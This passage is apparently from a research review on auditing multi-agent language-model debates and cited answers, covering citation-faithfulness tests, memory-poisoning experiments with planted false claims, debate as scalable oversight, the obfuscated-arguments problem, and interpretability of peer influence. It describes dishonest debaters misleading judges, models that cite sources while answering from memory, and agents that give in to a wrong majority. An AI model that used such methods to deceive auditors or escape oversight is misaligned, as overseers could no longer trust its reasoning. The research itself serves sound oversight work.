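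The citation format may matter more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it could cite the altered document alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed only one citation per sentence, so citing the altered passage meant dropping the original. Running both formats on one model would test this. The low rates on RAGTruth are also a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

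### Changing the fact in the source

Planting words tests whether a citation moves when it shouldn't. Wallat and colleagues also point out that altering the relevant information in a cited document should change either the answer or how the model reaches it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use this approach in *Cited but Unused*, and it is also the third check in the streetlight example. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, they conclude that it answered from memory.

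Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. In the four largest models tested, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The replacement has to be thorough. An earlier version left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it would have relied on the unaltered passage, so small, plausible changes are a better test of ordinary reliance.

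Entailment checkers were no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory, even though the passages had been altered to contradict the remembered values. With unaltered passages, this result would be expected, since a remembered fact and a copied one can both match the source. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the claimed value, yet the checker gave these claims a higher average support score (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214). The checker therefore failed at the second check as well as the third.

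In 25.7% of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the altered value and the value it recalled, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. These answers are more useful to an auditor, but the original scoring rule discarded them as undecided because they contained both values.

### The Active Provenance Gate

These experiments concern single answers. A debate also needs a summary, and the model that writes it may report an agreement that the agents never reached. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, propose the Active Provenance Gate, which blocks a summary unless nearly all of it is supported by a closed set of documents. They tested it on simulated crisis committees that had to divide a fixed budget.

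1. After the debate, a program collects the public transcript, the documents that the agents retrieved, and the agents' private notes, including their strategic intentions. It adds nothing after this point.
2. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, drafts the summary.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acts as auditor and decides whether the collected material supports each sentence.
4. The program divides the number of supported sentences by the total. If the result is at least 0.95, it publishes the summary.
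5. Otherwise, it sends the unsupported sentences back to the first model with a hint to remove or soften them. The system allows up to three attempts.
6. If the summary still fails, the program publishes a Divergence Report, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that seem to conflict.

A summary with one unsupported sentence meets the threshold only if it has at least 20 sentences. A ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0.90 and fails.

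In high-conflict simulations, the average share of supported sentences rose from 28.8% in the first draft to 61.7% after repair, but the gate still blocked 75% of the summaries. In low-conflict simulations, the share rose from 18.3% to 58.6%, and the gate blocked 60%. Masłowski and Chudziak take the difference in blocking as evidence that the gate responds to conflict. But first drafts had a smaller share of supported sentences when conflict was low, which doesn't fit that explanation well. With only 90 runs in total, the difference in blocking could also be due to chance.

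The set-up also makes fabricated agreement more likely, because the drafting prompt encourages consensus and has no option to report that there was none. A summariser with that option might have needed far less correction.

The choice of auditor made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash audited summaries written by the same model, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 63.3% of summaries that tried to reconcile incompatible positions and let the rest through. Nobody compared its verdicts with human labels. The same auditor also guided the repairs and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the drafts to that auditor.

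Checker errors could also block good summaries. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) found that two checkers each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 claim-evidence pairs. If an auditor wrongly rejected 16% of supported sentences, independently of one another, a fully supported 20-sentence summary would reach 0.95 only about 15% of the time. With a 2% error rate, it would pass about 94% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate is unknown, so some blocked summaries may have been sound.

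In a small study, 33 people compared the gate's output with an ordinary summary. In the high-conflict scenario, 75.8% judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence. Average trust in it was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the invented compromise.

### When agents' own messages count as evidence

The gate treats the transcript as evidence alongside the retrieved documents. The transcript is the right source for a sentence about the debate, such as "one agent argued that the lights cut accidents". But if the summary states that the lights did cut accidents, the auditor can count that claim as supported because an agent made it, even though the council report doesn't establish a cause.

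Repetition makes this worse. If two other agents accept the claim, the transcript contains three statements of it, which may all come from one misreading of passage 2. The private notes are also a problem, because an agent's plan to argue for a position is not evidence that the position is true. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that the gate compares summaries with the collected material and not with external reality. The limitation is greater than that implies, because the score doesn't even show whether a claim agrees with the retrieved documents.

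One remedy would be to label each sentence in a summary as a statement about what agents argued or a statement about the world. The transcript could support the first type, but the second would need a retrieved document. Reporting a separate score for each type would show how much of the summary rests only on what the agents said.

In their paper on DiMo, He and Feng describe chains of evidence annotated with web addresses, which would give an auditor documents to open. They designed the system to work with web pages and databases, but tested it on standard commonsense and maths benchmarks. The results therefore don't show whether the addresses would exist, whether the pages would support the claims, or whether the agents would use them. In the published equations, the Knowledge Supporter receives no document, so text labelled "supporting knowledge" may come from the model's memory.

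### Showing agents the conflicting claims

Contrary evidence can also disappear before a debate starts. Systems with a shared memory often settle contradictions automatically and pass only one version to the agents. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing agents the whole ranked set of conflicting claims. Each claim came with its provenance, including who wrote it, how much the system trusted it and whether a later claim had replaced it.

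Researchers stored facts from long conversations and planted a false alternative to the right answer for each of 122 questions. Each false answer was dated 30 days later than the true one, so a system that prefers recent information would choose it. Three agents then debated for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer.

| What the agents received | Answer score, out of 1 | Planted answers that succeeded |
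|---|---|---|
| Only the top-ranked claim | 0.116 | 22 of 122 |
| All the conflicting claims, with provenance | 0.456 | 7 of 122 |

The answer score measures how closely the words match those of the correct answer. Both versions used about the same number of tokens.

The advantage is large, but the attack was designed to beat a ranking based on recency. When the false claim came first, the agents in the top-ranked condition never saw the true one. Showing agents both claims gave them a chance to find the right answer, but a ranking that reliably put the true claim first might have done just as well. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of seeing both claims from the benefit of seeing their provenance.

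The size of the effect also depends on a setting that Khan and colleagues changed after their first run. They had planned to retrieve at most 40 stored facts per question, but that limit excluded three quarters of the planted contradictions, and the improvement on questions with a planted claim was only 0.084. The table's figures use a limit of 200. They report both results, and the change is reasonable, since agents can't benefit from a conflict that the system never retrieves. However, all the runs used one model. A smaller test on Wikipedia documents also showed a clear benefit only on questions where the system had retrieved a conflict.

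The researchers also tried to keep false claims out of the memory by scoring each new claim partly on whether it mentioned people and things already stored there. All the planted answers mentioned them, because the researchers had built those answers from existing entries, but only 53% of the correct answers did. The filter at first rejected none of the 122 false claims, and it rejected only three after several repairs. With the higher retrieval limit, it reduced the answer score by 0.075, mainly because it marked true claims as outdated.

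Giving the agents the complete conversations was still more accurate than any retrieval method, but it used about 13 times as many tokens. Passing conflicts on to the agents helps an auditor mainly because the trace then contains the rejected claim as well as the accepted one. If the agents receive only the accepted claim, their messages won't show that there was a conflict.

### Giving weight to evidence instead of agreement

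Chang and Chang propose in *TRACE* that a debate's conclusion should get its weight from an evidence ledger, which records the audited evidence that emerged, and from how the agents' beliefs changed in response. They give agreement little weight because models tend to share errors. They count a debate as a serious test only if the proposer and critic have separate contexts, the critic aims to find faults, the agents start with different beliefs, and an outside standard settles the result.

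One of their measures is the share of belief change that happens alongside new evidence:

warranted share = belief change in turns with new audited evidence / total belief change

Suppose the agents initially put the probability that the streetlights reduced accidents at 0.8. It falls to 0.5 in the turn when someone adds the daytime figures to the ledger, then to 0.3 in a turn with no new evidence. The total change is 0.5, of which 0.3 came with evidence, so the warranted share is 60%. The measure is crude because it counts all of a turn's change as warranted if the turn adds any evidence, even irrelevant evidence. Agents may also need an extra turn to think through evidence they already have, and the measure would count that turn's change as unwarranted.

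Two further tests check this more directly. In the first, an auditor removes a decisive piece of evidence and has the case judged again. The verdict on the streetlights should change if the auditor removes the daytime figures, but not if the auditor only rewords an agent's rhetoric. In the second, a judge that took no part in the debate receives the ledger without the transcript. If it reaches a different verdict, the agents' agreement may have depended on something other than the recorded evidence.

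Neither test fully covers the fourth check, because evidence that nobody found will be missing from the ledger too. *TRACE* includes fields for counter-reasons and missing evidence, which at least prompt someone to look for them, but Chang and Chang report no performance results. They also warn that its automatic gates check whether a record's fields are consistent, not whether they are true. An agent that invented a council report and described it consistently could pass every gate, so an auditor would still have to look for the report.

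## How well people and models judge from the record

The argument for using debate as an oversight method concerns judges who can't check every step and source, because the record is too long or the subject too difficult. In experiments, debate has helped such judges most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't read. In other settings, the benefit has been small or absent. Nearly all of these experiments measure whether the judge chose the right answer, which a judge can do without finding the error in the wrong one.

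### Why an opponent should help

Suppose one agent in the coach problem argues for four coaches and another argues for three. The second agent points to the line that gives 154 people, and the judge only has to add 130 and 14 to check it, without checking the seats, the division and the rounding. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score if two strong players finish the game from there.

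For debate to work, the opponent has to find the flaw and present it in a form the judge can check, and the judge has to recognise it, even as the other agent tries to hide it. Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which implies that flaws are easier to show than to hide. They add that agents must not be able to lie about the evidence they reveal. For example, there is no point in debating whether a coin landed on heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

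"AI safety via debate" tested two agents that competed to convince a simple image classifier by revealing individual pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The rules let the agents choose which pixels to reveal but not alter them, whereas agents that debate in words can also make things up.

### Early tests with people

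The first large tests with written arguments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used two-option questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They paid writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer and pick short supporting excerpts. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments.

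Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the excerpts but no arguments. With the excerpts, judges knew where to look, and adding the arguments did not measurably improve their accuracy. This may be because the two writers never answered each other, so nobody pointed out flaws in either argument.

The same group therefore added a round of rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. After the rebuttals they were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the rebuttals helped.

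### Debaters who can read what the judge can't

Later experiments hid the story from the judge entirely. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from a university debating team, as debaters and judges. Two debaters who could read the story defended opposite answers, and software confirmed that their quotations were genuine. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to end the debate.

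The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts had a limit of 900 words. The researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

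| Debaters | Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Michael and colleagues | People | No figure | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, in Michael and colleagues | People | No figure | 80% | 78% |
| Language models, in Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models, in Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The two GPT-4 results in the second row are statistically indistinguishable. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and rarely addressed its opponent's arguments. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

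The result most relevant to an auditor comes from Khan and colleagues' experiment. Human judges who read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters after each round, at least on the questions tested.

Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements on finished debates that people made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. An auditor could use confidence to decide which debates to send to an expert. Very high confidence was less reliable in Michael and colleagues' debates, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

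Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate. This is encouraging for the oversight argument, since it suggests that effort spent on winning helps the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But Khan and colleagues warn that training had already inclined their models towards honesty, so deceptive models might behave differently.

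Michael and colleagues also examined the debates in which the judge chose wrongly, apparently 24 in all. In 46% of them, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. A reader can therefore miss a flaw even when the record contains both the flaw and an objection to it.

### Why the hidden text matters

Reading comprehension with a hidden story is a favourable test for debate because the judge starts out close to guessing and every genuine quotation supplies a fact the judge didn't have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can but is less capable. The study used nine tasks, including maths, logic and graduate-level science, with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually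 debated, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the source article, and on other tasks the advantage was small or absent. Judges did no better with a debate about a hidden article than when they could read the article themselves.

A likely explanation is that when debaters have no private evidence, they can give the judge only arguments, and assessing those takes the same skill as answering the question. A judge who can't solve a physics problem may be unable to tell which of two derivations is sound. An objection helps if it reduces the dispute to something the judge can easily check, such as the sum of 130 and 14, but many disputes can't be reduced that far. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that judging a debate may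 be unfamiliar to models because developers train them to answer questions directly.

Quoted evidence only partly explains judges' accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters, and over more rounds, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote it.

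Results from debates that quote sources hidden from the judge are less relevant to auditors who can open the sources themselves. These auditors are more like the judge who could read the article, for whom Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in debate. A debate could still save them time by pointing to the right page, as Parrish and colleagues' excerpts did.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a consultant is usually assigned the wrong answer half the time, and a useful model is wrong less often. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate where one agent chose its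 side, judges caught many more of its wrong choices and were slightly less likely to accept its right ones.

### When people know which answer the model prefers

An auditor usually knows the system's answer before reading the reasoning, and may be inclined to believe it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

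In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. All could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

To see how both can be true, suppose an auditor reviews 100 such answers, 75 of them right, and switches to the other option whenever the model seems wrong. If the auditor catches 10 of the 25 errors but also rejects 10 of the right answers, the total is still 75. An auditor who catches 40% of the errors therefore does better than accepting every answer only if they reject fewer than about 13% of the right ones. That limit falls as the model becomes more accurate.

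In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People may search for what they expect to find, in which case access to sources doesn't guarantee a good audit.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues argue that participants could have done well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. That strategy doesn't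 require them to evaluate the model's reasoning, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

### Flaws that neither agent can find

In the reading experiments, an honest debater could read the whole story and find the passage that refuted a lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe a dishonest agent that gives an argument with many plausible steps. At least one step must be false, but neither agent knows which, so the honest agent can't point to the flaw.

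Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the candidates into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The number is in fact the product of two different primes of about 300 digits each, so exactly one of her 100 claims is false. Her opponent Bob has run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but such tests don't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long with any published method.

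If Bob challenges one range at random, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false claim. Even then, Alice can divide that range into 100 smaller ones and make him guess again. Her claims about the other ranges are true, so if he chooses one of those, she seems to the judge to have survived the challenge. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her won't reveal it.

Bob could avoid the problem in this case by showing the judge the quick test. The problem is serious when he has good reason to doubt a conclusion but no short argument against it. Irving and colleagues avoid it in their prime-counting game by assuming perfect play, so Bob can always name the half of the range with the false count.

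*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Bob can now give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Those estimates are compatible with one of the 100 ranges containing a factor, so they don't support Alice's conclusion. To beat him, she would have to identify a range for which 99% is clearly wrong, but she can't tell the ranges apart any better than he can.

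Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest agent can win this game with computing power comparable to its opponent's, but only if arguments are stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Alice's argument is unstable because lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% is enough to defeat it. Even if the number were prime, an honest Alice would lose with the same argument. She would need a stable one, and the proof assumes that one exists. It also assumes that the judge is good enough at evaluating the smallest claims. The proof doesn't establish how many real questions meet the stability condition, which is an empirical matter.

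An argument can be unsound even if every objection to it failed, because the other agents may have been unable to find the flaw. An objector who suspects an error but can't locate it may still give an auditor useful information, which is lost if the record reports only the winning side.

### Looking for low confidence

An auditor who can't rely on objections to expose every flaw might also check the probability the model gave each token as it wrote. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probabilities indicate bad reasoning. They used logarithms, so a token given a 90% probability scores −0.11 and one given 10% scores −2.30.

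In Keramati and colleagues' debates, a Constructor makes the case for an answer, an Auditor looks for errors and gaps in that case, and a Synthesizer reads both and decides. They designed versions for maths and factual questions, but report results only for scoring student essays. In the essay debates, GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides, with the Constructor arguing for a range of scores and the Auditor challenging the Constructor's reading of the essay.

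Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated each response from 1 to 3 on whether it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited specific evidence. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence, major contradictions or departures from the assigned role. A flagged response received a total of 0.

Keramati and colleagues then measured how well the token probabilities separated flagged responses from unflagged ones. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged response looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflagged one. With 5 flagged responses and 20 unflagged ones, there are 100 possible pairs. If the flagged response looks more suspicious in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

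The AUROC was 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. The Auditor's job is to find errors, and criticism can take many forms, so it may write improbable words even when its reasoning is sound. Low confidence would then be a poorer warning sign for the Auditor than for the Constructor.

With an AUROC of 0.804, most warnings could still be false. A score with that AUROC might catch 70% of critical failures while also flagging 25% of sound responses. If 50 out of 1,000 responses contained a critical failure, the auditor would receive 35 real warnings and about 238 false ones.

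The true figures may also be lower, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest results. People didn't confirm the failures, so the experiment shows how well one model's confidence predicts another model's opinion. An auditor can use the method only if the system saves the probabilities, because the text doesn't contain them.

### An auditor that doesn't know the answer

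The auditor in RAudit, Chang and Geng's system, judges a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer. It scores the logic, the evidence, the treatment of alternatives, and whether the reasoning supports the kind of causal claim being made. It then sends the original model a critique, and the model revises. The experiments audit one model at a time, so they don't show whether a debate would make the auditor's job easier.

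In one test, Chang and Geng added a wrong hint to each of 500 school maths problems. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. In one response it calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to match the hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer back to 45. After firm critiques of this kind, its accuracy rose to 96.6%. Some of that recovery may have come from the second attempt itself, since Chang and Geng compared the result only with a single unaudited attempt.

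The wording of the critiques also affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% with the wrong hints, 98.0% after firm critiques and 94.4% after polite ones. In one case it had correctly found that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget once fees were included. The polite critique suggested that the hint of $11,403 might mean they had overlooked a setup fee, and the model invented one. An auditor can therefore introduce an error into a sound record.

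The results were worse on 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected 77.4–91.2% of errors, depending on the model, but the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. They also abandoned 21.2–32.4% of their correct answers after a critique. GPT-4o ended up 2.2 points less accurate than before the audit, although the auditor had detected 83.2% of its errors.

These figures don't fit together well. At the published rates, GPT-4o should have gained about 9 points. The accuracy figures may come from a different selection of questions. The broader finding, that detecting an error and getting it corrected are separate problems, doesn't depend on the exact rates.

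Chang and Geng also had two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, judge the same responses. According to GPT-4o's judgements, critiques led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to correct 30 more answers than it made wrong, but according to GPT-5.2's, Claude made 11 more answers wrong than it corrected. An evaluation with a single model judge can therefore mistake a net harm for a net benefit, or the reverse.

Finally, there were 51 causal questions that no model answered correctly under any form of critique. The models wrote orderly, consistent arguments for wrong answers, so an auditor that checks for consistency had no grounds to object. Catching these errors would take knowledge from outside the record.

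### Scoring how the agents debate

A judge can also assess the exchange instead of individual steps. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose four measures of the process. They are engagement, responsiveness, how evenly influence is spread among the agents, and whether views converge gradually. Engagement, for example, is

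E = Σ q(a, t) · |x(a, t) − x(a, t − 1)| / (A(T − 1))

Here x(a, t) is agent a's position in round t, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. q(a, t) is a model's rating of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1, A is the number of agents, and T is the number of rounds. The sum covers every agent and every round after the first. If one of three agents moves from −1 to 1 in the second round with reasoning rated 0.8, and the others don't move, engagement is 0.8 × 2 / 3 ≈ 0.53.

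Pitre and colleagues compared the measures with people's judgements by showing annotators 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics. Three annotators chose the better debate in each pair.

| Measure | Agreement with people's choice |
|---|---|
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 51–57% |
| A model's overall judgement | 56–63% |
| Whether the final positions were stable | 59–64% |
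| The agents' satisfaction with the outcome | 59–66% |
| The four process measures combined | 70–75% |

The ranges cover both subjects and several combinations of models, and guessing would give 50%. The process measures matched people's choices better than the outcome measures did throughout. But the researchers had told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same qualities that the process measures score. The result therefore shows that the formulas capture what the annotators looked for, but not that people would value those qualities without being told to, or that debates with high scores reach better conclusions.

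A test on 100 multiple-choice questions gives better evidence on the last point because these questions have right answers. The combined process score correlated with correctness at 0.52–0.57, compared with 0.35–0.39 for a model's judgement and 0.17–0.20 for consensus. When the majority was wrong at first, debates with high process scores ended in the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores.

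Part of that gap may be built into the measures. Two of them rise when agents change their answers, and a group that starts with a wrong majority will rarely recover unless some agents change theirs. An auditor could still use low scores to choose which debates to read first, but a high score isn't a substitute for reading a debate, because agents can respond to one another attentively and still all accept the same false premise.

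### Judging an answer and auditing a record

None of these experiments measures whether a debate trace is easier to audit than a single chain of thought. That would require measuring how many errors readers find, how long they take and how many sound steps they wrongly flag. How often judges choose the right answer is a poor substitute, since a judge can pick the right side just because the other debater seemed evasive.

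Some experiments measure part of how well people and models judge from the record. In the single-round test by Parrish and colleagues, judges took a median of 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without. Chang and Geng measured how many errors a model auditor detected. Their data on correct answers that models abandoned show how the models reacted to criticism, not how often the auditor criticised sound steps. Benchmarks for automated error localisation test whether a model can identify the step containing the error, but not whether a debate would have made that step easier to find.

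A direct test would mix questions on which a model makes known errors with questions it answers correctly. One group of readers would see a debate about each question, another would see a single chain of thought from the same model, and both would mark the steps they thought were wrong. A third group could see a chain of thought followed by one critique, to show whether readers benefit from the full debate or just from an objection.

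Debate might help readers find more errors, because objections draw attention to weak steps. But it might also lead them to flag more sound steps as errors, since a debater told to disagree will attack those too, and the extra text might slow them down. If readers found 12 of 20 errors with debates and 10 with single chains of thought, but took three times as long with debates, it might be better to spend the extra time having a second reader check the chains of thought.

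## What inspecting the model's internals adds

Even a reader who finds every error in a debate knows only what the agents wrote. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine what it computes between reading a message and writing an answer. They have traced how a peer's message affects an agent's answer and, in a few simple cases, compared a model's account of its method with the method it used. Most of the models they have studied are small, and each result covers only a fraction of what the network does.

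### Reading, blocking and replacing

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token. Attention lets a token's hidden state take in information from earlier tokens, so an answer can depend on a message several paragraphs back.

Kumarappan and Mujoo give an example that helps explain the main methods. Llama-3.1-8B gets a multiple-choice question about what Kant considered good without qualification, and picks D, a good will. When the prompt also contains three other models' arguments for A, right action, it picks A.

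A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state without changing it. A researcher records hidden states from many questions, trains the probe to predict something from them, such as the right option, and tests it on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

Attention knockout stops later tokens from taking in information from chosen earlier ones. A researcher could use it here to block attention to the three arguments. If the model's answer goes back to D, the arguments acted through the blocked connections. If the answer stays at A, they may have influenced it by another route.

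Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The researcher takes the state at some layer from the run without the arguments, inserts it at the same layer in the run with the arguments, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer returns to D, the difference between the two states at that layer was enough to change the answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the last token before the answer on 400 questions. The arguments had lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764. Patching restored none of this at layers 10 to 12 of 32, 0.289 at layer 14, 0.668 at layer 16, and almost all of it from layer 18 onwards.

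That last result is unsurprising, because a late patch overwrites nearly everything that determines the next token. The earlier patches are more informative. After a patch at layer 12, the remaining layers restored the wrong answer, so they must still have been taking in information from the arguments. This process was mostly complete by layer 18. Patching the components separately showed that attention was responsible, which nobody could have learned from the transcript.

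### Readable but barely used

Batra and colleagues tested whether a model uses information that a probe can find. When they described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, a probe on Qwen could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.85. Yet the peer's status affected Qwen's decisions only about a seventh as much as the peer's stated track record did.

The gap between the effects of status and track record varied between models. On Llama, status moved the margin between the two answers by 0.011 and track record moved it by 0.876. On Gemma, the figures were 0.793 and 1.905, so status did have a considerable effect there. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

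The track record might have had more effect because it changed the hidden state more. To check, Batra and colleagues scaled the track-record and status differences to the same size before patching them in. Track record still had roughly 4 times the effect of status on Qwen, 14 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma. This rules out size as the explanation, but it doesn't show where the model weighs a source's reliability, because they patched the last layer, where the hidden state is almost the output.

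Even the claim that information can be read from hidden states needs a control. In a separate check, Batra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, which should have made them useless, but many could still separate moral questions from knowledge questions because hidden states differ by topic. At Qwen's best layer, a tenth of these probes scored about 0.93 or higher. An auditor who compared a score of 0.85 only with the 0.5 expected by chance could easily mistake a difference in topic for a discovery.

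### How a peer's message reaches the answer

Batra and colleagues also used knockout to find out how a disagreeing peer's message influences an agent. They blocked attention to the message from everything after it and compared the result with replacing the message by neutral filler:

share removed = (m(message) − m(blocked)) / (m(message) − m(filler))

Here m is the margin in favour of the peer's answer. If m is 2.0 with the message, 0 with filler and 0.4 after blocking, blocking removed 80% of the message's influence.

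Blocking removed 132% of the influence on Llama, 117% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen. A figure above 100% means the margin fell below its level with filler, which Batra and colleagues interpret as removing all of the influence.

Qwen differs because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token. By the time the agent answers, that summary has mixed the peer's words with everything else, so there is no separate connection to block. The summary is the most likely route for the remaining 20%, but Batra and colleagues inferred this from the network's design and did not disable the summary. Qwen is the only one of their three models with such layers.

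Blocking an equally long stretch of the agent's own previous response raised the peer's influence by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, so blocking just any text doesn't weaken that influence. Blocking the peer's message only at the token where the agent chooses its answer removed at most about 30% of the influence, so most of it had already passed into the text between the message and the answer. An auditor who looked only at what the model attends to as it answers would miss most of the peer's effect, and on a model like Qwen, even a complete map of attention would miss some of it.

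### A premise that survives agreement

When an agent gives in to its peers, the transcript shows the new answer but not whether any trace of the old one remains in the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such traces using two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to connect the building to Spain and then Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". Scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

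Ni and Zou used a tool that takes a hidden state and ranks the words the model is ready to produce. They checked whether the unwritten middle step ranked in the top 100 of more than 100,000 tokens just as the agent gave its answer. They then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated place or institution ranked that high.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Middle step still readable | Agents that gave in, earlier answer hidden | Middle step still readable, earlier answer hidden |
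|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 89% | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 73% | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 36% | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 71% | 25 points |

An agent can therefore state the majority's answer while its hidden state still contains the premise behind its own answer. This is compatible with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that pressure replaces the answer in the middle layers, since the premise may remain after the answer is replaced.

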